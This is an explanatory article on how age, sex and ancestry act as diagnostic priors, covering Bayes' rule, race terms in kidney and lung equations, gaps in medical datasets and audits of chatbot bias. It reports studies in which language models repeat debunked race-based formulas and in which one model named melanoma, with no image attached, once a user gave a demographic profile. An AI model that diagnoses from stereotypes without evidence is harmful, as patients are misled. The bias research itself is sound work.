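# Demographic priors in AI-assisted diagnosis: how age, sex and ancestry shape model outputs, and how to test for bias

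## Age, sex and ancestry as starting probabilities in diagnosis

Age, sex and ancestry make some diseases more likely than others before anyone has examined the patient. Melanoma is more common in older white men, lupus in women, and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs) in Black adults in the United States. A demographic prior is the probability a clinician assigns to a disease based on these characteristics, before considering the patient's own findings. The disease's base rate is how common it actually is in a stated population. A good prior is close to the base rate for people like the patient.

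Software now makes these judgements too. Clinicians and patients put cases to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and genetics laboratories use software to pick out suspicious variants in a patient's genome. These systems have demographic priors in the practical sense that changing only the patient's age, sex or ancestry may change the answer. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a tool needs a little probability to separate the medically justified changes from those that come from stereotypes or patchy data.

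### Bayes' rule in odds form

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that clinicians think could still explain a patient's illness. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee of the National Academies, describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information and revise the probability of each disease on the list. They repeat this until they have reduced their uncertainty enough to act, and they can start treatment without being certain of the diagnosis.

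How far should each new finding move the probability? Bayes' rule, which Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, trace to 1763, gives the answer. It is easiest to use in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 1 in 100 chance is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how often it occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. If a test is positive in 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who don't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. A finding with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds of disease, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

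Two hypothetical patients have the same positive test result, which has a likelihood ratio of 10. Among people of the same age, sex and ancestry, the disease has a base rate of 1 in 1,000 for patient A and 1 in 100 for patient B. The result raises patient A's odds from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%, and patient B's odds from 1:99 to 10:99, about 9%. If a biopsy then adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability rises to about 91% for patient A and about 99% for patient B.

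| Combined likelihood ratio of the evidence | Patient A (prior 1 in 1,000) | Patient B (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 (first test) | 1% | 9% |
| 300 (a middling amount) | 23% | 75% |
| 10,000 (test and biopsy) | 91% | 99% |

The gap between the patients is about eight percentage points after both the test and the biopsy, but the consequences are very different. After the test, at 1% and 9%, a doctor might reasonably send A home and order a scan for B. The disease is the most likely diagnosis for both patients after the biopsy, at 91% and 99%. In between, the gap is much wider, as the row for a ratio of 300 shows. The prior therefore matters most while the evidence is weak or moderate, as it usually is at a first appointment, and strong evidence eventually outweighs it.

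Multiplying ratios like this is valid only when each finding adds new information. Fever and chills often occur together, so a doctor who multiplies in both at full strength counts much of the same evidence twice. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring scheme for language models' answers, reserves its top mark for updating that avoids both this mistake and base-rate neglect, which is forgetting how rare a disease is. The National Academies committee illustrates base-rate neglect with pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that classically causes headache, sweating and a racing heart. Clinicians may overestimate the chance of the tumour in a patient with high blood pressure and all three symptoms because the patient fits the textbook description so well.

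*Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* calls clinicians natural Bayesians who update probabilities by judgement and seldom use a formula. It adds that some of them don't know how common a disease is in patients with particular characteristics. A clinician's demographic priors can therefore be as hidden and inaccurate as a model's.

### Sex, gender, race and genetic ancestry

Age is the simplest of the three because it is a number and is usually recorded correctly. Sex and ancestry need more care because medical records often use one word for several things.

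Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs. Gender refers to identity and social role. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) treats them as related but distinct, warns that people often conflate them, and advises against using one as a proxy for the other. For example, a transgender man may have a cervix and ovaries, but a diagnostic prior based on the "M" in his record will put his chance of ovarian cancer at zero.

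Race and ethnicity are social categories, and patients usually report their own. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct that sorts people into a hierarchy and varies by place and period, and it rejects race as a biological concept. It defines ethnicity by a shared national or regional background and the associated culture and history. Race can still help predict disease, because racism, poverty and poor access to care make people ill and can affect some racial groups more than others. A real difference in disease rates between racial groups may therefore have little or nothing to do with genes.

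The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) defines genetic ancestry as the paths through a family tree by which a person inherited DNA from particular ancestors. Nobody can observe those paths directly, so researchers measure how similar people's genomes are, group similar people together, and call each group a genetic ancestry group. They then often give the group a geographic or ethnic name. Coop (2022), in *Genetic similarity versus genetic ancestry groups as sample descriptors in human genetics*, argues that these labels seem less arbitrary than social ones because they were produced statistically, yet readers keep giving them a social meaning. Coop recommends that the field move away from such labels and describe people by genetic similarity instead.

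Social categories of race and ethnicity match genetic ancestry only loosely. In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) analysed the genomes of 230,016 unrelated people in the United States and found gradients rather than the separate clusters that census categories would suggest. About 93% of the genetic variance lay within the self-identified race and ethnicity groups. Participants who called themselves Black or African American had on average 83% African and 14% European ancestry, but 483 of them, about 1%, had at least half European ancestry. The Hispanic or Latino category was looser still, with African ancestry averaging 5% in California and 32% in New York. A model that uses "Hispanic" to infer something about a patient's genes is averaging over people with very different ancestries.

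Race, ethnicity and geographic origin correlate with genetic ancestry, but they are a poor basis for genetic inference. *Guidance on use of race, ethnicity, and geographic origin*, written by journal editors, also recommends that genomic research stop using these categories as stand-ins for genetic ancestry groups. It still supports their use in research on health disparities, where the social category may be what the researcher wants to study.

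### How a language model acquires its priors

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model picks up links between diseases and demographic groups from this text, not from a table of disease rates entered by hand. If articles about lupus mostly describe women, the model has to reproduce that pattern to predict the articles well, so the association ends up in its weights. Developers then tune the model further. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) describes two versions of this stage. OpenAI trained models on which answers people preferred, while Anthropic relied more on a written set of principles. Either kind of tuning can change how a model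 handles race and sex, even though the original text stays the same.

The text itself gives a skewed picture of who gets ill. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched a 1.2-trillion-token collection that imitates the training data of an early Meta model, and counted race and sex words near mentions of 18 diseases. Only about 8% of the mentions had a race word in the surrounding 100 words. Among those race words, terms for Black people made up 46%, against a 12% share of the US population. (Some of that is an artefact, since "black" is also a colour, and writers often leave whiteness unstated.)

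A model's priors do not simply copy these counts, so an auditor cannot read them off the text. Hansen and colleagues compared the counts with patient cases written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and found that a slight excess of Black patients in the text on hypertension went with a very large excess in the model's cases. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were underrepresented in the text relative to the real rate, but overrepresented in the model's cases. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a smaller model built for clinical text, using words such as "refused" and "compliance". In 7 of 12 pairings of a word with a racial or ethnic group, the model's association ran opposite to the word's frequency in the corpus. The set of words is small, but it is enough to show that auditors need to test the model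 itself to find its priors.

A model that has a prior must also combine it properly with evidence. Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked which was which. They then revealed that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and asked again. Both models' answers were close to what Bayes' rule required. But the test was easy, because in nearly every trial the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero, and with evidence that decisive the prior no longer affects the answer.

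Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used intensive-care records to test how an earlier risk estimate affects a model's answer. They kept the patient's current data fixed and varied the earlier estimate given to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's final estimate of the patient's risk by 26 percentage points. The earlier estimate was made up for the experiment, so the result shows that a starting number can shift the model's answer even when it contains no information about the patient. When the made-up estimate pointed the wrong way, the average error rose from 0.33 to 0.59 on a scale of 0 to 1. The main model was small (8 billion weights) and the priors were not demographic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the systems that hospitals buy.

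### How a genome becomes a short list of variants

In rare-disease genetics, ancestry matters because diagnosis depends partly on how common a variant is in a population. Sequencing a patient's genome turns up millions of variants, places where the DNA differs from a reference copy, and perhaps one or two of them cause the disease. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project narrowed them down. Its software kept variants that probably alter a protein and that fit the pattern of illness in the family. Because a variant many people carry is too common to explain a rare disease, the software also required a low allele frequency, the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the variant. The limit was below 0.1% for a dominant disease, where one altered copy of the gene is enough, and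 below 1% for a recessive one, where both copies must be altered. Finally, the software set aside variants outside a panel of genes that experts had linked to the patient's type of disorder.

The filters left a median of one variant per patient, and none for about 40% of the 29,405 patients. Clinical scientists reviewed the remaining variants by hand and recorded about 9% of them as the cause of the patient's disease. Some of the rest were harmless, and others were variants of uncertain significance (VUS), which scientists cannot classify as harmful or harmless on current evidence. Gene prioritisation means ranking a patient's candidate genes or variants by how likely each is to cause the disease. Some tools sort with fixed filters like these, others compute a score, and researchers have also tried asking a language model for the ranking.

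The frequency filter works as a prior, and its results depend on whose DNA is in the reference database. Tallman and colleagues describe a patient with intellectual disability and a variant in the gene *CHAMP1*. The software used a version of gnomAD, a large public reference database, that did not contain the variant, so the variant passed the filter as extremely rare. But among 114 people in an East African ancestry group, 5 of 228 chromosomes carried it, a frequency of 2.2%. Although five is a small count, a true frequency ten times lower would still exceed the 0.1% cut-off. The variant had looked rare because the database included too few people of similar ancestry to the patient.

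### Four ways a prior goes wrong

The simplest error is a prior that doesn't match the base rate in the patient's population. The prior may be out of date, come from another country, or be based on records that understate a group's illness because doctors tended to miss it (label bias). A tool that gives every patient the general rate also makes this error for anyone whose group has a different rate. In the worked example, using a base rate of 1 in 100 for patient A raises the estimated probability from 1% to 9%.

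A prior can also get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong. Women are much more likely than men to have lupus, but Hansen and colleagues point out that learning can exaggerate this difference until a model treats lupus as a disease only women have. Men with lupus may then be missed. Exaggeration is harder to spot than an invented difference, because anyone who checks the claim will find that it is partly true.

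Double counting happens when the same demographic fact enters the calculation twice. Suppose the general rate is 1 in 1,000 and patient B's ancestry raises the odds about tenfold, which is where the 1 in 100 came from. A doctor types "pre-test probability 1%" into the tool and also mentions the patient's ancestry, so the tool multiplies the odds by ten again. After the first positive test, it puts patient B's probability at about 50%, when the right answer is 9%. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Laboratory results from race-adjusted equations can lead to the same error, since they already include the adjustment.

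The last error is override, where the prior outweighs findings that should have outweighed it, or substitutes for findings that don't exist. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested an extreme case by asking models to interpret medical images without attaching any. Claude Opus 4.7 declined every time to diagnose a "skin mole" when the prompt gave no demographic details, but named melanoma in 94 of 100 runs when the user claimed to be a 65-year-old white man. Most moles are harmless even at that age, so an accurate prior would not have put melanoma first. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", with Claude declining every time.

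Melanoma is more common in older white men, and Vohra acknowledges that either a learned stereotype or an accurate estimate of prevalence could shift the diagnosis in this direction. Distinguishing between the two requires comparing the model's answers with real disease rates and testing it on cases whose findings are strong enough that the answer should change.

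## Deciding whether a demographic fact should change the diagnosis

Even an accurate demographic prior can mislead if a clinician or a model uses it at the wrong point. Four questions help to decide whether age, sex or ancestry should move a particular patient's diagnosis:

1. Does the disease rate differ in this patient's population?
2. Does the demographic fact still add information once the clinician knows the findings?
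3. Does it stand in for something measurable, such as a genotype or an exposure?
4. What does an error in each direction cost?

If the disease rate doesn't differ between groups, or the patient's findings already account for the difference, the demographic fact should have no effect on the diagnosis. If the fact stands in for something a laboratory can measure, the measurement is usually the better guide, though it may be slow or expensive. The probability of disease that justifies acting depends on the burden and benefit of acting. Suppose a test's burden, in money and trouble, is 1 unit, and finding the disease early is worth *r* units to the patient. If the probability of disease is *p*, testing is worthwhile when *p* × *r* is greater than 1, so the threshold is 1/*r*.

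### Age, sex and ancestry in practice

Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries of the head, is a clear case for using age in diagnosis. Almost all patients are over 50, so a new headache with a tender scalp points to it far more strongly at 75 than at 25. Age adds information even after a scalp exam and blood tests, because other illnesses can cause the same findings, and it isn't a proxy for something a doctor could measure instead. Missing the disease also does more harm than treating it by mistake, since an untreated patient can go blind within days, while a patient treated by mistake takes steroids until a biopsy comes back. Doctors therefore often start treating an older patient while they are still unsure.

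When a 25-year-old arrives with sudden pain low in the abdomen, one dangerous possibility is an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and makes up roughly 1 to 2% of pregnancies. Sex is a proxy here for whether the patient has the organs to become pregnant and whether the patient is pregnant now, both of which a doctor can find out directly. A pregnancy test costs very little and a missed ectopic pregnancy can kill, so anyone who could be pregnant should have the test, whatever sex is on the record. After a reliable test comes back negative, knowing the patient's sex changes the probability of this disease by almost nothing.

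The ancestry example with the most complete numbers uses a social category, Asian American, instead of ancestry itself. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 US adults to predict type 2 diabetes from age and body mass index alone. Among everyone the model gave a 1% risk, about 1% had diabetes, but among the Asian Americans in that group, about 2% did. The model still underestimated their risk when the researchers added ten more facts about each person, including waist size, family history and income. So the category adds information, and it stands in for something the survey hadn't captured.

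Coots and colleagues set the benefit of finding diabetes at 70 times the cost of a screening test, so screening is worthwhile when the risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. An Asian American with a true risk of 2% but a predicted risk of 1% would go unscreened. This person would lose a real but modest expected benefit of 0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4 times the cost of a test, or $40 if a test costs $100.

### Patients who don't fit the usual profile

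A low prior means that a diagnosis needs more evidence. Treating it as if it ruled the disease out is an error, because that amounts to setting the prior odds to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so odds of zero stay at zero however strong the evidence is.

Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs and gut with thick mucus, affects roughly 1 in 3,000 White newborns and 1 in 15,000 Black newborns in the United States. Suppose a child has repeated chest infections, poor growth and greasy stools, and these findings have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000 (an invented figure). The probability of cystic fibrosis is then about 25% for a White child and 6% for a Black child. The standard test measures salt in the child's sweat. Both children should have it despite the fivefold difference in priors, because the test is painless and cheap and a missed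 diagnosis can mean years of lung damage.

Heart attacks in women are a less extreme example. American women have their first heart attack at about 72 on average, roughly six years later than men, so a woman of 50 with chest pain starts from a lower probability than a man of 50. That lower prior doesn't justify skipping a heart tracing and a blood test for damaged heart muscle, because the burden of these tests is small compared with the harm of sending her home in the middle of a heart attack.

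Men account for about 1 in 100 breast cancers. This is a good reason not to offer every man a mammogram, since nearly all of the scans would find nothing. But it doesn't justify reassuring a man who has found a hard lump behind his nipple, because the lump makes him more likely to have breast cancer than the average man.

### Counting a group difference twice

Double counting is easiest to see in genetics, because a genotype can fully explain a difference between two groups. In the hypothetical population below, people with a certain genotype have a 20% risk of a disease and everyone else has a 1% risk, regardless of group. The groups differ only in how common the genotype is.

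| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share carrying the genotype | 2% | 16% |
| Risk before a genetic test | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Risk after a positive test | 20% | 20% |
| Risk after a negative test | 1% | 1% |

A doctor is right to consider the group before the test, since belonging to group 2 multiplies the odds of disease by 3, but the group adds no information once the result is known. If the doctor (or a model) applies the odds ratio of 3 again to a carrier in group 2, odds of 20 to 80 become 60 to 80, and the estimated risk rises from 20% to 43%. That could persuade someone to have preventive surgery. The same mistake after a negative test raises the estimate from 1% to 3%.

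The right multiplier is the odds ratio between the groups among people with the same genotype, which here is 1. Real genotypes often explain only part of a difference. If a ratio of 1.2 remained after accounting for genotype, the carrier's risk would be 23%. But published odds ratios usually compare whole groups, so anyone combining one with a genetic result needs to check what the study adjusted for. In rare-disease work, ancestry may also have already affected the list of variants, through the allele-frequency filter used to produce it.

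### The race term in the kidney equations

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter the blood. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate, called eGFR, is given in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. A value below 60 can indicate chronic kidney disease, and in the United States a value of 20 or less lets a patient start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant.

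Race entered the eGFR calculation in 1999. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, traces its inclusion to the observation that Black patients had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other patients with the same measured GFR. The 1999 equation therefore raised every Black patient's result by 21%. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, report that the stated justification was that Black people have more muscle, and call this a misconception. A 2009 successor cut the increase to 16%.

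For a Black patient whose age, sex and creatinine gave an eGFR of 18 before the race term, the 2009 multiplier of 1.159 raised the result to 20.9. That patient could not start building up waiting time, but a White patient with the same age, sex and creatinine could.

The creatinine difference was real, and the race term made the estimates more accurate for Black patients on average, but race was a proxy for something else. In *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025) searched the genomes of 18,979 Americans with mixed African and European ancestry for variants linked to creatinine levels. The strongest link was near *GATM*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make creatine, from which the body produces creatinine. The leading variant had an allele frequency of 41% in the African ancestry group and 0.1% in the European one. When the researchers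 adjusted for ten such variants, the link between African ancestry and creatinine almost disappeared.

They chose and scored those variants in the same people, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is, and they didn't measure GFR directly. Even so, the finding shows how crude the multiplier was. The leading variant had a frequency of 41% in the African ancestry group, so about a third of that group would carry no copy of it, yet the equation raised every Black patient's result by the same percentage.

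In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new eGFR equation without race. Its developers had refitted the whole formula, so results fell for Black patients and rose slightly for everyone else. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* puts the share of Black adults with an eGFR below 60 at 7.1% under the 2009 equation and 9.9% under the new one. Among other adults the share fell from 7.5% to 5.9%. Deleting the race multiplier without refitting the formula would have lowered Black patients' results more. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that this would have moved an extra 981,038 Black adults below 60.

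The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022, and from January 2023 it made hospitals restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. At one large Chicago centre, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients regained time, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 regained none because the centre couldn't find the old laboratory results needed to prove their case. Nationally, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years by June 2025, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. In a news report on the same research, Lapid writes that there were 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black candidate listings, with no significant change for other candidates.

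A lower eGFR can also limit a patient's treatment, because many cancer drugs require a lower dose or can't be used when kidney function is poor. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early drug trials. Without the race term, the number who would have been ineligible or needed a dose adjustment rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. If those patients' kidneys were working well, the new estimate would have led to undertreatment. Underestimating kidney function can therefore help a patient seeking a transplant but harm the same patient during cancer treatment. When a decision depends on eGFR, using a second blood marker such as cystatin C, which is less affected by muscle, is better than relying on either equation.

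### The race term in the lung equations

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, including how much in the first second (FEV1). Tall people blow out more than short people, so doctors compare the result with the normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. For decades, many doctors also adjusted for race.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) gives a more complicated history of race adjustment in lung testing than the usual account. In the 19th century Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor, used spirometer readings to claim that Black people's lungs were 20% deficient. But in 1978 US workplace regulators required a race adjustment for cotton workers to protect Black applicants, whom employers might otherwise have rejected for low readings. The main American and European lung societies recommended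 race-specific equations in 2005, and a widely used international set followed in 2012. In 2022 researchers published a race-averaged replacement, which gives each of the original racial groups equal weight and applies one formula to everyone. The two societies now recommend it.

The choice of equation changes how many people are classed as having impaired lungs. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied the 2012 equations for White and Black people to Black adults in a US survey. Their average normal FEV1 was 3.5 litres by the White equation and 3.0 litres by the Black one, so someone who blows out 2.6 litres is at 74% of normal by the first and 87% by the second. The White equation classed 36.9% of the Black adults as having impaired lungs, compared with 9.3% by the Black equation. The race-averaged formula falls between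 the two. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied it to patients' existing results, which moved 22.8% of Black patients to a more severe category and 19.3% of White patients to a milder one.

Researchers can test kidney equations against a person's measured GFR, but they can't test lung equations against the lung volume a patient *would have had* in good health. If Black Americans blow out less air partly because of dirtier air and more dangerous jobs, a race-specific "normal" counts some of that damage as healthy. Supporters of the change point out that a given lung volume carries about the same risk of death in Black and White patients, so the same reading ought to count as equally serious in both.

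That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an equation can predict deaths well without correctly describing healthy lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately unrealistic equation that gives every adult the same normal value regardless of age, sex or height. It predicted who would die within ten years better than either serious equation, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, against 0.64 for the race-averaged version and 0.60 for the race-specific one. This is probably because old people have smaller lung volumes and die sooner.

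### Race-aware and race-free prediction

Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. The argument over these calculators depends on what each one is for.

The economist Charles Manski makes the best case for keeping race. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021) compares a doctor who knows a patient's risk given the usual facts, *P*(disease | *x*), with one who also knows the patient's race, *P*(disease | *x*, *z*). The second doctor can always ignore *z* and decide as the first would, so the extra fact can't make the best available decision worse. It makes the decision better whenever the right treatment differs with *z*. On this view, leaving race out harms patients of every race. In the diabetes example, some Asian Americans miss a test they need, while some White Americans have one they don't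 need.

Critics of race-based tools object that race is a social category and that doctors should want a plausible causal mechanism before using it. Manski replies that prediction needs only a reliable association. For example, doctors ask whether a woman's mother or sisters had breast cancer, even though they don't know how much of the family pattern comes from genes and how much from shared surroundings. He concedes that data on DNA and environment might one day make race irrelevant, and the *GATM* work suggests roughly this for creatinine.

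A more practical reply is that the benefit may be small. Coots and colleagues accept that the race-blind diabetes model is badly inaccurate, but estimate that adding race would leave the screening advice unchanged for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Those whose advice changes are close to the threshold, where testing and not testing are almost equally good. With a $100 test, adding race is worth about $1.50 per person overall and just under $8 per Asian American. If using race reduced trust in the health system even slightly, that could outweigh the gain. But the calculation assumes there are enough tests for everyone who should be screened. If budgets allowed screening for only the half of Americans at highest risk, Coots and colleagues estimate that the benefit to minority patients would be about ten times larger.

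The best argument against using race is that the tool may be predicting the wrong thing. Manski's proof assumes that the doctor has accurate probabilities of the outcome that matters, such as disease, but a lung equation predicts how a healthy person's lungs would perform. If the "healthy" figures for one group already include the effects of pollution, greater statistical accuracy makes the harm harder to see. Manski agrees that a tool that predicts the wrong thing will be biased, but argues for changing what it predicts, because dropping race wouldn't correct that error.

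An equation that leaves out race still makes assumptions about why groups differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that the race-averaged lung function equation moves a Black adult's expected FEV1 62% of the way from the Black value to the White one. In effect, it treats 62% of the gap as damage from living and working conditions. Their earlier estimate of that share, from US survey data, was 26%. The 26% could be too low because it can't include exposures the survey missed, but the 62% is a by-product of giving the groups equal weight and has no evidence behind it.

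Manski's argument is strong where a tool predicts a disease that doctors can confirm independently, and where each patient's treatment depends only on that patient's interests. It is much weaker for an equation that defines what counts as normal. Medical societies have decided case by case whether to include race. They have removed it from the equations for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies have kept it in calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, because they judged that the loss of accuracy from removing it would unfairly affect underserved patients.

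Patients seem less troubled by race in these tools than many doctors are. Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator, but only 47% were comfortable with a postcode. 13% thought that race should never play a part in clinical decisions. However, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the calculator, didn't see themselves in any of the racial categories offered.

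### Discarded formulas in chatbots

Language models were trained on decades of text written while the race-based equations were standard. In 2023 researchers asked four commercial chatbots nine questions about race and the body, five times each. Young and Matthews (2026) recount in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that every model gave some answers that repeated debunked race-based medicine, and that the answers varied from one run to the next. Some included race in the kidney calculation even though the question hadn't mentioned it. Google's medical models did somewhat better on the same questions in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*. Med-PaLM 2 rejected the false premises about lung capacity and brain size, but some of the other failures recurred.

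Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed up with a more exact test in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or White), asked three models to estimate each patient's GFR, and fitted the old kidney formula to the replies to get each model's race multiplier. GPT-4's was 1.153, almost the same as the 1.159 in the 2009 equation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.227, larger than in any of the official equations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 1.008, close to no adjustment. For the patient with an eGFR of 18, Claude's multiplier would raise the estimate to 22.

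All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Young and Matthews tested newer models and detected no racial difference in pain ratings, but rating pain is a different task from recalling a formula. None of these studies put the 2023 questions to the leading models of late 2026. A hospital can check its own tool in an afternoon by entering the same age, sex and creatinine several times each with "Black" and with "White". The two estimates should be identical under the 2021 equation.

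## Checking who is missing from clinical records and genomic databases

A hospital can delete a race term from a formula because the term is explicit. The assumptions a model learns from data are harder to find, so it helps to know whose data the developers used. If the data include too few people from a group, the model's estimate for that group will be mostly noise or will describe everyone else instead. If doctors recorded a disease less often than it occurred in a group (label bias), the estimate will be too low, and more records of the same kind won't correct it. If the data combine several populations under one label, the estimate will be an average that may not fit any of them.

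### When the records understate disease

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, but doctors diagnose and record 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. The records then show rates of 9% and 6%, and a model trained on them uses those rates as its priors. After a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of disease should be 53% for a patient in either group, but the model gives 50% for a patient in the first group and 39% for a patient in the second.

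An audit that uses the same records will miss this error. Among patients the model gives a 6% risk, 6% have the diagnosis on file, so the model looks accurate. To find the error, an auditor needs an outcome that doesn't depend on whether a doctor suspected the disease, such as the result of a blood test that everyone in a study had.

The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help from nurses. It did not use race, and it predicted the cost of each patient's future care, which billing records capture well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual illnesses. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system had been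 spending less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so cost understated how ill Black patients were. Correcting for this would have raised the share of Black patients in the group getting extra help from about 18% to 47%.

Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, suggests that such failures happen partly because the people running a system don't understand it, even when their organisation has completed its risk assessments. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the case fairly well, because anyone who had asked what the score predicted would have learned that it was an amount of money.

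Chest X-rays are harder to judge because there is often no second measure of illness to compare with. The large public collections hold hundreds of thousands of images, too many to label by hand, so software labelled them from the radiologists' original reports. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on these collections and counted how often the models classified an abnormal X-ray as normal. In the Boston collection this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that errors in the labels, and differences in how common disease was between groups, could produce a similar pattern. Both concerns are reasonable. If radiologists overlooked more disease in some groups, the labels for those groups are wrong, and no test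 based on them can measure how much disease the models miss.

Treatment records have the same weakness. *Women receive less active medical treatment than men* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a review led by the University of St Andrews, which found that women and men with comparable conditions are persistently offered different treatment. A model trained to predict doctors' treatment decisions will reproduce that difference, even if every entry in the records is accurate.

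### Who is in the hospital datasets

Researchers have built a lot of medical AI on a few American datasets. MIMIC, probably the most widely used set of hospital records, comes from a single hospital in Boston, and roughly two-thirds of its patients are White. The best-known chest X-ray datasets come from that same hospital, Stanford's hospital in California, and a government research hospital in Maryland. A model can score well on all of them without having been trained or tested on many patients from the rural South, let alone from outside the United States.

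Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026) describes a new study that found considerable gaps in the image databases used to train skin-disease models. *Precision oncology without borders* reports that 77% of 5,729 tumours in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of sequenced tumours, came from White patients and 12% from Black patients. Although 12% is close to the Black share of the US population, it amounts to only about 690 tumours spread over several kinds of cancer, which is too few to detect mutations that occur in 5 to 10% of Black patients.

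Health records take in large numbers of people more cheaply than studies that recruit volunteers. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* looks at genetic studies of coronary disease, stroke and heart failure. In publications since 2024, more than half of the participants each year came from datasets linked to health records, and the median number of ancestry categories per study nearly tripled in four years. However, the records include only people who have seen a doctor. People who seldom do, perhaps because they arrived in the country recently or have no insurance, may be missing however large the dataset grows, and those who do appear may be unusually ill.

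A buyer can first ask how many patients and how many *cases* the data includes from each group, and where the labels came from. The answers may not exist, because makers of commercial radiology AI often don't report results by demographic group, which a researcher quoted by Osaka Metropolitan University calls a "systemic problem". Someone with access to the data can also search it for misleading correlations that a model might learn. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes software from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that does this. For example, if one clinic treats most of the Black patients and also owns an old scanner, a model may learn to recognise the scanner.

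### The ancestry make-up of genomic databases

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of many people to find common variants associated with a disease. Participants have always been overwhelmingly of European ancestry. In the latest count in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026), from mid-2025, the European share was 90.53%.

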